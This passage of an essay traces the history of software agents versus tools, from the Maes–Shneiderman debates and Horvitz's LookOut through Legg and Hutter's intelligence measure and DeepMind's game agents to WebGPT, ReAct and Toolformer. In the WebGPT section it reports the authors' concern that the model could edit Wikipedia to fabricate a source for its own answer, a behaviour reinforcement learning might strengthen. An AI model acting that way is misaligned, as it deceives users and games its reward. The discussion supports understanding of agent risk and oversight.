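Shneiderman's supporters believed that a good enough interface would make agents unnecessary. Maes answered that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. This is a strong reply because it applies even when the interface is good and the user is knowledgeable, since some people simply don't want to do the job. Shneiderman replied with a list of discontinued products, including Microsoft's Bob, which used cartoon characters as on-screen partners, and several that accepted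 typed English. He also pointed out that Maes had co-founded Firefly, a film and music recommender whose website never used the word "agents" and whose visitors made their choices by clicking.

By then Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) gave their written positions for the March debate, including Maes's claim that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". But on stage she called the two approaches complementary and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that clever adaptive methods could run "below the table", as they do in a car engine, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He said that her closing slide, on user understanding and control, could have been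 his own.

A member of the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes are serious. Maes said she had chosen problems where an error does little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman said that operators who can't predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

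Shneiderman and Maes did not settle the question of responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but didn't see why agents differed from other software in this respect. She dismissed the difference too quickly, because someone dragging sliders sees each step and can reverse it, whereas the owner of a Kasbah agent may find out only that the album has sold for $9. Shneiderman gave the example of his autofocus camera, which a colleague used to photograph the March debate. It focused on a poster in the background and ruined most of the pictures, and Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer.

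### What happened to the agents

The organisers of the March conference admitted in a press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (CHI 97, 1997), that successful agents were "very rare today". Businesses had invested in them anyway. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, quote the researcher Hyacinth Nwana, who warned in 1996 that any information-based organisation that ignored agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". In 1999 Nwana and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest that investing in agents put companies at greater risk than ignoring them.

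The agent that most people met was Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paperclip nicknamed Clippy that appeared while they worked and offered to help. Users ridiculed it, and Microsoft quietly dropped it from later versions of Office. In *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) treat Clippy as an example of the general problem that an agent has to know what its user wants and people can't easily tell it. In their example of booking a flight from London to Delhi, a human assistant knows that nobody wants to spend nine hours in Moscow to save £10, but a 1990s program would have needed a rule for that and for every similar nuance.

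Wooldridge and colleagues list three other causes: software couldn't understand ordinary language, home computers were too weak to run useful AI, and the platforms for building agents didn't fit the way programmers worked. Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, which makes an agent platform, so they have a commercial interest in the third cause. The first two are easier to accept, since they applied to everyone.

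The Delhi example also helps explain why the graphical interface, with its windows, menus and icons, prevailed for two decades. A traveller looking at a list of flights can skip the one that stops in Moscow without having stated a preference about stopovers or even known she had one. An agent, unlike a list, has to infer that preference, and its occasional wrong guesses do more than waste the user's time. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, argued that a surprising change makes people stop to see what happened and then worry about what the program will do next. He cited EAGER, a program that watched for repeated actions and displayed a smiling cat when it was ready to take over. It did well on two specific tasks in a test with seven people, but designers found the approach hard to generalise.

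Some of Maes's ideas did succeed. The organisers of the interface design conference UIST wrote in *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (UIST, 2026) that neither side had "won", and that the agents had continued under names such as personalisation and recommender systems. Most of these systems make suggestions, and a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

### When to act and when to ask

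In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out twelve principles for combining user control with automated action in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He blamed the problems with agents on poor guesses about what users wanted, bad timing, too little thought about the downsides of acting, and too few chances for users to steer or correct the result. His principles include asking the user when in doubt, making the service easy to dismiss, and doing less but doing it correctly.

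He tried them out in LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that he would want to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then fill in an appointment, ask first or do nothing. If a message was too vague to yield a day and time, LookOut opened the calendar at the likely week. The user could correct the appointment and had to save it himself.

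Horvitz chose between the three options by expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. If *wanted* and *unwanted* are the values of acting in each case, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

expected value of acting = p × *wanted* + (1 − p) × *unwanted*

and the same formula, with different values, applies to asking and to doing nothing. Suppose the values are these:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
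|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is then best when p is below 0.4, asking is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and acting is best above 0.8. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. If that lowers its value from 0.7 to 0.2 and the other values stay the same, LookOut should act without asking only when p is above about 0.93. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

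If the values stay fixed, a program that gets better at interpreting messages will ask the user fewer questions, because more of its probability estimates will fall near 0 or 1, where a question isn't worth the interruption. The user then makes fewer decisions even though nobody has changed the rule. Karnofsky's plan to skip human review of steps that had proved reliable would work in much the same way. In both designs, people keep control mainly while the program's estimates are uncertain or its reliability is unproven.

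### Demand without competence

Delegation appeals to people whenever they have more work than they can attend to, but they won't delegate to something that does the work badly. The 1990s are a good test of this, because people were overloaded and companies were spending money on agents. Demand was not enough to make agents spread widely then, and they caught on only for tasks that required little competence, such as recommending films.

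Shneiderman had a different explanation: people want control and a sense of having done the job themselves. That is surely true of some work. But people accepted recommender systems, which decide out of sight what to show them, so they don't object to every loss of control. They seem to object when the program is unpredictable or its mistakes are serious. This fits Horvitz's formula, in which a program needs more confidence before acting if a mistake would do more harm, so a program good enough to pick a film may not be good enough to buy a plane ticket.

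Overload made agents attractive, but Maes was wrong that people had to delegate. They went on clicking through a far larger web themselves for two decades.

Language models have since removed much of the difficulty that Wooldridge and colleagues put first, because users can now state a preference in ordinary words and the model can fill in much of what they leave out. But travellers were still booking very few hotel nights through AI in August 2026. Unfamiliarity and suppliers' bans may explain part of that, but a wrong booking also costs somebody a lot of money.

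Shneiderman, who was due to debate Maes again at UIST in November 2026, hasn't changed his mind. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026) proposes adding menus and tick-boxes to chatbots, so that users can see the available styles and formats instead of facing an empty box. He told the researcher Chirag Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)", because only people have intentions. Shah replied that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn. Shneiderman's definition of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's, since it would include a program that buys the tickets. His point is about who is responsible, and it holds however competent the program becomes.

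The wait for agents to become competent better explains when customers might accept them than what researchers chose to work on. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, a "standard model" was emerging by the mid-1990s that defined AI as building agents that act on people's preferences. Researchers kept that definition after the products had failed.

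## How reinforcement learning made the agent the measure of intelligence

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, taught a generation of students that AI is the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. That definition appeared in the preface, and the jacket called the textbook "the intelligent agent book". Russell and Norvig covered search, logic, planning, learning, language and robotics, and asked how each algorithm might fit into a larger agent.

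The book's agents did not have to do much. In one example, a program examines satellite images and its only action is to print a category for each scene. Karnofsky would have called that program a tool. A student could therefore accept that AI was all about agents and still spend a career on software that only prints its results. At least one lecturer, who admired the book and taught from it for two years, mostly skipped the agents in class because their connection to the material often seemed either forced or too obvious to explain.

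Researchers kept using the vocabulary anyway. A later textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines the field as "the study of intelligent computational agents". But calling a program an agent doesn't commit anyone to letting it act on the world. Researchers who wanted to measure a machine's intelligence numerically made a stronger commitment. They borrowed their framework from reinforcement learning, which scores an agent by the reward it receives.

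### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, was a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected ten definitions of intelligence, most by psychologists, and looked for common features. Nearly all described an individual dealing with an environment. The definitions also implied goals, since they included ideas such as success or adjustment, and they emphasised learning, which matters only if the individual can't foresee every situation. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

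Legg and Hutter also considered definitions of intelligence that mention no goal. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon had called intelligence "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". They asked whether a library or the internet would then be intelligent, and decided that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it for a purpose. They granted that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

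That last step is hasty, because a program with no goal of its own can still answer questions, and people can check and use the answers. The formal version of the definition avoids the problem by treating an answer as an action. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins both coins if the guess is right. The player counts as an agent even though it only guesses.

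In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can never exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the score. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

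Suppose there are only two environments. One consists of questions and has a K of 1. The other consists of tasks that require action, such as booking a hotel in Lisbon, and has a K of 2. A system that can only answer questions earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. An agent is slightly worse at answering but earns 0.9 in both.

| Environment | Weight | Answering system | Agent |
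|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (K = 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tasks (K = 2) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Total score** | | **0.5** | **0.675** |

The agent wins although it gives worse answers. It would still win if it earned only 0.7 in each environment. With the scores in the table, the answering system would win only if questions carried more than nine-tenths of the total weight.

But this comparison scores the machine without the person using it, which ignores what a tool is for. If a traveller carries out the system's advice perfectly, the two of them together earn 1 in both environments and score 0.75, which beats the agent. The formula can be applied to the pair because Legg and Hutter let π be anything, including "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Engelbart had wanted to improve this combination of a person and a machine.

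Legg and Hutter ranked several imaginary agents to show that the formula gives sensible results. IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays only chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it could pick up some regularities in almost any environment. Agents that plan ahead score higher still. In one small environment, for example, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide or climb it. Resting for the first two cycles earns 1/32 and then 1/64, about 0.05 in total, while climbing earns nothing at first and then 0.25 on the way down. A program that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because no computer can calculate K.

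*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle the weights are arbitrary, though in the example above they would have to be very uneven to change the winner. *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection. A child may work through the visual puzzles in an IQ test without caring about them, and people would ordinarily still judge the child's intelligence by the result. The reply was that Legg and Hutter put the goal in the environment, so whoever designs the test decides what earns a reward. This answers the objection, but it also means that a system could score well without wanting anything, as Karnofsky had said about tools.

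Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not rule out tools, and a careful reader could have used it to praise them. It matters because Legg and Hutter intended it as a goal for AI. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), which gave an earlier version of the definition, added that it "describes what we want to achieve in machines". They also acknowledged that reinforcement learning already used the framework, so it is hard to tell how much the formula influenced anybody. It may have mainly given a philosophical justification to people who already enjoyed training agents.

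### The people who wanted to build one

The Singularity Institute, whose warnings Karnofsky was assessing in 2011, started out trying to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky founded the institute, now called MIRI, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such a machine safe. It didn't immediately give up on building one. Its tax forms until 2006, quoted in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, stated that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

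*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person at first, which would redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent than anyone. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnology could wipe out the human race. The early products in the plan were tools, meant to pay for a machine that could "decide what to do next". One was an intelligent debugger that would help programmers find mistakes, and Yudkowsky hoped the savings would support a whole AI industry.

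Yudkowsky was writing for people who found the idea of building an AI exciting. "Every true hacker wants to code an AI and save the world," he wrote. In January 2001 he told a mailing list that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers, and another member asked to see the funding and staffing plan. A year later Yudkowsky guessed that about 80 per cent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into friendliness.

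Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur, brought together a wider circle with the same ambition. His start-up Webmind had employed Legg, and he was collecting chapters for a book with the working title *Real AI*. One chapter was Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The book eventually appeared as *Artificial General Intelligence*, a phrase that Legg had suggested to Goertzel. Goertzel and his colleagues held a workshop on the subject in Maryland in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008. Most academics at the time thought talk of AGI was disreputable. As a result, the people who came were probably those who wanted to build a whole mind and were willing to look foolish, since a researcher who wanted a better program for reading X-rays could go to a respectable conference.

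Legg moved through all of these groups. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong post, traces his interest in AGI to a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), his doctoral thesis at a Swiss university, explored AIXI, and the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 the two of them founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. (Both Legg and Hassabis took the dangers of AI seriously, which makes the choice odder.)

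*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* goes further and says that the institute's plan to build a world-altering AI predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join in. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions were separate from his plan to build an AI, and that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. The commenter has the stronger case, at least on methods. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need enormous amounts of brilliant hand-written code, whereas DeepMind set out to have machines learn from rewards. If DeepMind's founders got anything from the early AGI enthusiasts, it was the belief that a general machine was worth attempting and that serious people could say so.

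The preference for agents is easier to trace. A year after DeepMind's founding, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the formula into a practical test, arguing that researchers couldn't reliably measure their progress without a precise definition of intelligence. Since nobody can run an agent through infinitely many environments, they sampled short random programs, used each as an environment and averaged the rewards. Joel Veness also helped build the Arcade Learning Environment, which turned dozens of Atari 2600 games into tests for learning agents. Legg and Veness both co-wrote DeepMind's best-known paper on those games, published in 2015.

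### Why games

Games have scores, so researchers don't have to decide what to reward, which is the hardest part of setting up reinforcement learning. Games are also easy to repeat. A robot that falls over may need repairs, but a program can lose at *Space Invaders* a million times overnight on several computers. The variety of games let researchers claim to be testing an agent in a range of environments, as Legg and Hutter's definition required. The public also understands what it means to beat a champion. Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy and then a designer of computer games, needed little persuading to use games for research.

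*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by DeepMind's Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, came out in December 2013. Their network received the last few frames of the screen and estimated, for each position of the joystick, how much reward would follow. This estimate is called Q. After each move, the training program compared the estimate with a target,

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that the move earned, max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for the best move from the new screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say that a shot earns 1 point, γ is 0.99 and the best next move has an estimate of 10. The target is then 10.9. If the network had estimated 8, the program nudged its internal numbers so that it would estimate a little higher next time. To discover what worked, the system made random moves, constantly at first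 and then about a tenth of the time.

Mnih and colleagues tested their system on seven games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. A 2015 study in *Nature* covered 49 games, using the same design and settings for each. The system reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

The training method was general, but the researchers still had to train a separate network for every game. A network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system scored zero. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before earning any points, and random joystick movements almost never get that far. With r always 0 and every estimate at 0, the target is also 0, so the network learns nothing.

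AlphaGo made a much bigger impression. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one before a huge television audience. DeepMind's engineers had first trained a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself, with a win as the reward. In 2017 their AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, without the human games, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. For people who already favoured learning by trial and error, this was very strong evidence, because human knowledge had helped at first but the program without it ended up stronger.

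This work didn't look dangerous. AlphaGo couldn't place its own stones, so Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher, sat across from Lee and placed them. An agent confined to a Go board or a video game can do no harm outside it, so the people training one had no particular reason to ask whether a machine that only answered questions would be safer. By the time agents had access to browsers and bank details, researchers had been training agents for years and considered it ordinary work.

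### OpenAI's goals and the web

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and adopted the same measure. In June 2016 it published a short list of goals, starting with a metric for "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" across a wide range of environments. This is almost the same wording as Legg and Hutter's definition, except that the goal now comes from a user. The environments would come from OpenAI Gym, a collection OpenAI had released that April, and would share one format so that a single agent could attempt games, robotics and language tasks.

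The other goals were a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could understand language, and a single agent that could play many kinds of games. OpenAI credited DeepMind as its inspiration for the games goal. For the language goal, OpenAI wanted an agent that would carry out a complex task from a description and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. It said researchers had promising methods for translation and answering questions, but none for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document. OpenAI planned to achieve everything on the list, including conversation, by building agents.

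Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016, was the most ambitious attempt to do this. It let an agent use more than a thousand games, websites and other programs as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI then, had always been a bit suspicious of games. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had wanted something more like an accountant, and couldn't see how games would lead to one. His part of Universe was an agent that operated web pages.

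It was far too early. An agent starting from nothing presses keys and clicks at random, and a website gives no points for getting halfway through a form. If a booking takes eight clicks in the right order, with 100 places to click each time, the chance of completing it by luck is 1 in 100⁸, or 1 in 10 quadrillion. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take about 300 years on average, and until then the agent would have nothing to learn from. *Montezuma's Revenge* had already shown the problem on a smaller scale.

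Human examples could make learning from reward easier. In *World of Bits* (2017), Tianlin Shi, Karpathy and colleagues recorded people doing web tasks, such as filling in flight-booking forms. They trained agents to copy the recordings, then let them practise for reward. The agents managed some of the simpler tasks but did much worse than people. Copying a few recordings doesn't teach a network what a departure date is, or that it should probably fill in the boxes above a "Search" button before clicking it.

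Karpathy thinks the agents failed because they lacked a good internal representation of the world, and that a developer has to get this from a language model first. The arithmetic supports this. If a network that has read a great deal of text about websites chooses the correct click 80 per cent of the time, it gets all eight clicks right about once in six attempts (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), which is often enough for it to learn from the rewards. Rewards were too sparse in Universe because its agents started with no knowledge, and the problem disappeared once developers trained a network by other means first.

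### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gave this way of working its best-known defence in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, made some satisfying progress, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computing power. The two methods that keep improving with more computing power are search and learning. Researchers find this lesson bitter because their own insight turns out not to matter much. Sutton wanted "agents that can discover like we can" and thought that building human discoveries into a machine only makes it harder to see how discovery works.

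Treating the agent as the measure of intelligence is partly a matter of taste, and the idea has some appeal. A machine that learns everything from the consequences of its actions doesn't depend on its makers' prejudices and has no obvious upper limit. Imitating people can seem like cheating by comparison.

In 2021 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, published *Reward is Enough* with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They hypothesised that every ability people associate with intelligence could arise from an agent's efforts to maximise reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that needs to eat has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and allow for rival squirrels, so pursuing that one goal would develop its perception, memory and social understanding. The researchers applied the same reasoning to language,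 and doubted that predicting text would be enough by itself, because people use language to get things done.

The claim that reward can be enough to produce intelligence is hard to refute, because evolution did produce people. But reward might be enough in principle and still require more trial and error than anyone can carry out, which is roughly what happened to Universe. The claim also doesn't imply that reward is necessary, and a developer choosing between two methods needs to know which of them works sooner.

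After language models succeeded, Silver and Sutton adjusted their argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They granted that training on human text had given AI a breadth that the game-playing systems never had. But they thought that good human data was running out, and that a system that imitates people cannot get far beyond what people know. As an example of learning from experience instead, they cited DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and then generated some 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its attempts. They wanted future agents to learn from continuous "streams of experience" lasting months or years, with rewards measured in the world. A health agent, for example, might be rewarded based on the user's heart rate and sleep.

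Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents pursuing long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to step in, and so require a great deal of trust. Karnofsky had worried about the same loss of control. Silver and Sutton accepted it for the sake of a machine that could make discoveries. Silver has since left DeepMind to run a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which suggests that he, at least, is committed to the idea.

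Karpathy takes nearly the opposite view of the history. In October 2025, he called the Atari period, when for several years everyone was training agents on games, "a misstep". He said that OpenAI had made it too, and that people had gone for "the full thing too early".

Karpathy also questions the comparison with animals that makes learning from reward seem natural. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, an ability that evolution built in and that the zebra can't have learned by trial and error. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate text from the internet, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". He thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and very little for solving problems.

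Patel put Sutton's side to Karpathy, arguing that evolution gave animals a way of learning rather than a stock of facts, so a network full of facts from the internet is a poor analogy. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks that training on text both fills the network with knowledge and builds the circuits that let it reason, and that the knowledge may hold agents back when they face something unfamiliar. He would like to remove most of that knowledge. He and Sutton are therefore closer than "misstep" suggests. Both want agents that cope with new situations, but they disagree about where to start.

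### Text prediction got there first

The first widely useful general system came from training a model to predict text, which suggests that building agents was not the best route to general ability. OpenAI provides something close to a controlled comparison, since it pursued both routes at the same time. In April 2019 its agent OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a complicated team game. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, it could play only *Dota 2*, and only with 17 of the game's hundred-odd characters. Two months before that match, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text and could do a little of almost everything, mostly badly. GPT-3, trained the same way on a larger scale, followed in 2020. After seeing a few examples, it could translate, answer trivia questions and write simple programs, although nobody had trained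 it specifically for these tasks.

Nobody had rewarded GPT-3 for reaching a goal, either. It was much closer to Henmon's "knowledge possessed", the definition that had reminded Legg and Hutter of a library. It also brought OpenAI closer to its goal of conversation than any of the company's agents had. In 2021 OpenAI disbanded its robotics team, ending its work toward a household robot.

Defenders of reinforcement learning can point out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with rewards based on human ratings before releasing it, which made it far more pleasant to use than the raw model. But ChatGPT still only responded to prompts. Silver and Sutton can also argue that imitation was a head start, like the human games that AlphaGo learned from, and that learning from experience will eventually do better. They may be right about the future, but imitation was still the first method to produce something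 that hundreds of millions of people wanted.

Legg and Hutter's formula has held up better than the methods used to train agents, because it measures a system's intelligence without specifying how to build the system. By its standard, GPT-3 was more intelligent than OpenAI Five, because it could earn some reward in far more environments. Researchers influenced by the formula had conflated the idea that intelligence is shown by reaching goals with the idea that the way to produce it is to train an agent on goals from the beginning. The second idea was wrong, or at least premature.

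A LessWrong book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that around 2019 the company underestimated how much language models would improve with size, and so fell behind for a while. Hassabis and his colleagues had looked down on OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. This is some of the better evidence that taste mattered in its own right, because a company following only the money would have switched to language models sooner. But DeepMind also built tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

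The research culture can't explain why general systems appeared when they did, and it has little to do with why a travel company would want software that buys plane tickets. It better explains why the laboratories, once they had a machine that could answer questions about nearly anything, kept working toward agents instead of treating that machine as the finished product. Karpathy's account of those years shows how people inside the field saw it. He describes language models as the part that developers have to get right "before you tack on everything else on top", and by "everything else" he means the agent he had been trying to build since 2016.

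## How a question-answering model becomes an agent

From 2020 until early 2023, it looked as though Karnofsky had been right. GPT-3 took in text and returned text. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gained 100 million users within two months, and it only answered their messages. It kept no goal from one conversation to the next and did nothing when nobody typed. Some people who had followed the argument since 2012 were surprised, because they had assumed that a machine able to talk sensibly about almost anything would need goals of its own.

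*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, compared Karnofsky's "default picture" with Gwern's claim that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. One reader credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in chatbots, but thought Gwern was winning because people were already turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Others called it a draw because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but much less agentic than its opponents expected. One of them said he would count himself very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete in five years and nobody had coordinated to keep them that way; within two years, companies were selling agents.

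Karnofsky's claim that a very general tool was possible has held up, at least for machines no smarter than their users. His claim that people would build tools by default fit 2022 well but 2025 poorly. At first, a short program was enough to turn a question-answering model into an agent.

### The loop

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave one of the plainest accounts of that program. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and they built four simple agents in order to test them. In each, a scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the actions it can take. The model writes some text about what to do next, then names an action. The scaffold carries out that action on a computer, and adds both the action and its outcome to the text that the model will receive next time.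 In outline:

```
text = goal + list_of_actions
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply is "finish": stop
    result = run(reply)
    text = text + reply + result
```

Suppose a hotel website has a function that counts nights. A guest who arrives on 3 March and leaves on 7 March stays four nights, but the function counts both dates and returns 5, so one of the site's automatic tests fails. If the goal is "fix the failing test", the loop might run like this:

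| Pass | Action the model proposes | Result the scaffold adds to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One failure: expected 4, got 5 |
| 2 | Open the file that counts nights | The code, which ends "departure − arrival + 1" |
| 3 | Delete the "+ 1" and save | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | All tests passed |
| 5 | Finish | None, because the loop stops |

The model does only what a chatbot does. On each pass it receives some text and writes some more, and that text is its only memory of the job. The system acts only through the line that contains "run". As with the last line of Karnofsky's program, changing this line to display the reply would make the system a tool again, and a person would have to type the command and paste the error message back in. Many programmers used ChatGPT this way in early 2023. The loop is also the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky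 in 2011, with a language model in place of the oracle.

### From WebGPT to Auto-GPT

OpenAI built an early version of the loop to get better answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser so it could look things up and cite its sources. On each pass, the model received a summary of the current page and replied with a command, such as to search, click a link or save a quotation. After at most 100 actions, it wrote its answer from the saved quotations.

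GPT-3 could not do this at first because it couldn't reliably write commands in the right format. So the researchers recorded about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, and trained a second model to predict those judgements. The best system wrote 64 answers and submitted the one the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted answer on Reddit 69 per cent of the time.

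WebGPT acted as an agent for dozens of steps, but the user got only an answer, as from a tool. Nakano and colleagues let it send searches and follow existing links, but not fill in forms. They pointed out that with forms it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model happened to try it. They thought the burden of proving safety should rise as models became more capable, even for web access during training. They credit the idea for the project to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who two years later co-wrote METR's tests of dangerous agents.

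The 6,000 demonstrations were unnecessary for a larger model. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, without changing any of them. They put one to six worked examples at the top of the text. In each example, a person had solved a similar task and typed a "thought" wherever it seemed useful. A thought only adds a line for the model to read on its next pass, and has no effect on the outside world. One example is that desk lamps are usually on desks, so the desks are worth checking first.

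That line about lamps suits ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does chores in a simulated house. With its best prompt, ReAct finished 71 per cent of the games. With the same examples but no thoughts, the model finished 45 per cent, and an older system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of chore finished 37. The paper's headline gain of 34 points is the gap between 71 and 37, so it depends on choosing the best of six prompts. The six prompts averaged 57 per cent, still 20 points ahead of the older system. On WebShop, a copy of an online shop with more than a million products, ReAct bought exactly the right thing 40 per cent of the time, about ten points better than earlier methods and 20 points worse than expert humans.

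Acting did not always help. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4 per cent, slightly below the 29.4 per cent that the same model reached by reasoning without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that invented facts or reasoning caused over half of those without lookup and none of ReAct's. But ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

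*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains, attributing them to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks. In its experiments, trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted the results. If that is right, the models of 2022 were following a pattern more than making plans. The criticism did not slow the method's spread, because anyone who could write an example could use it. By March 2026, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, a paper about industrial 3D printing, was presenting ReAct as a general method.

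Researchers at Meta taught a model to use tools in a different way. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started with an ordinary collection of web text and had a small language model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other programs. They ran every call, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. If L⁺ is the model's prediction penalty when it sees the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of its penalties with no call and with a call but no result, then the call stays in the text when

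L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

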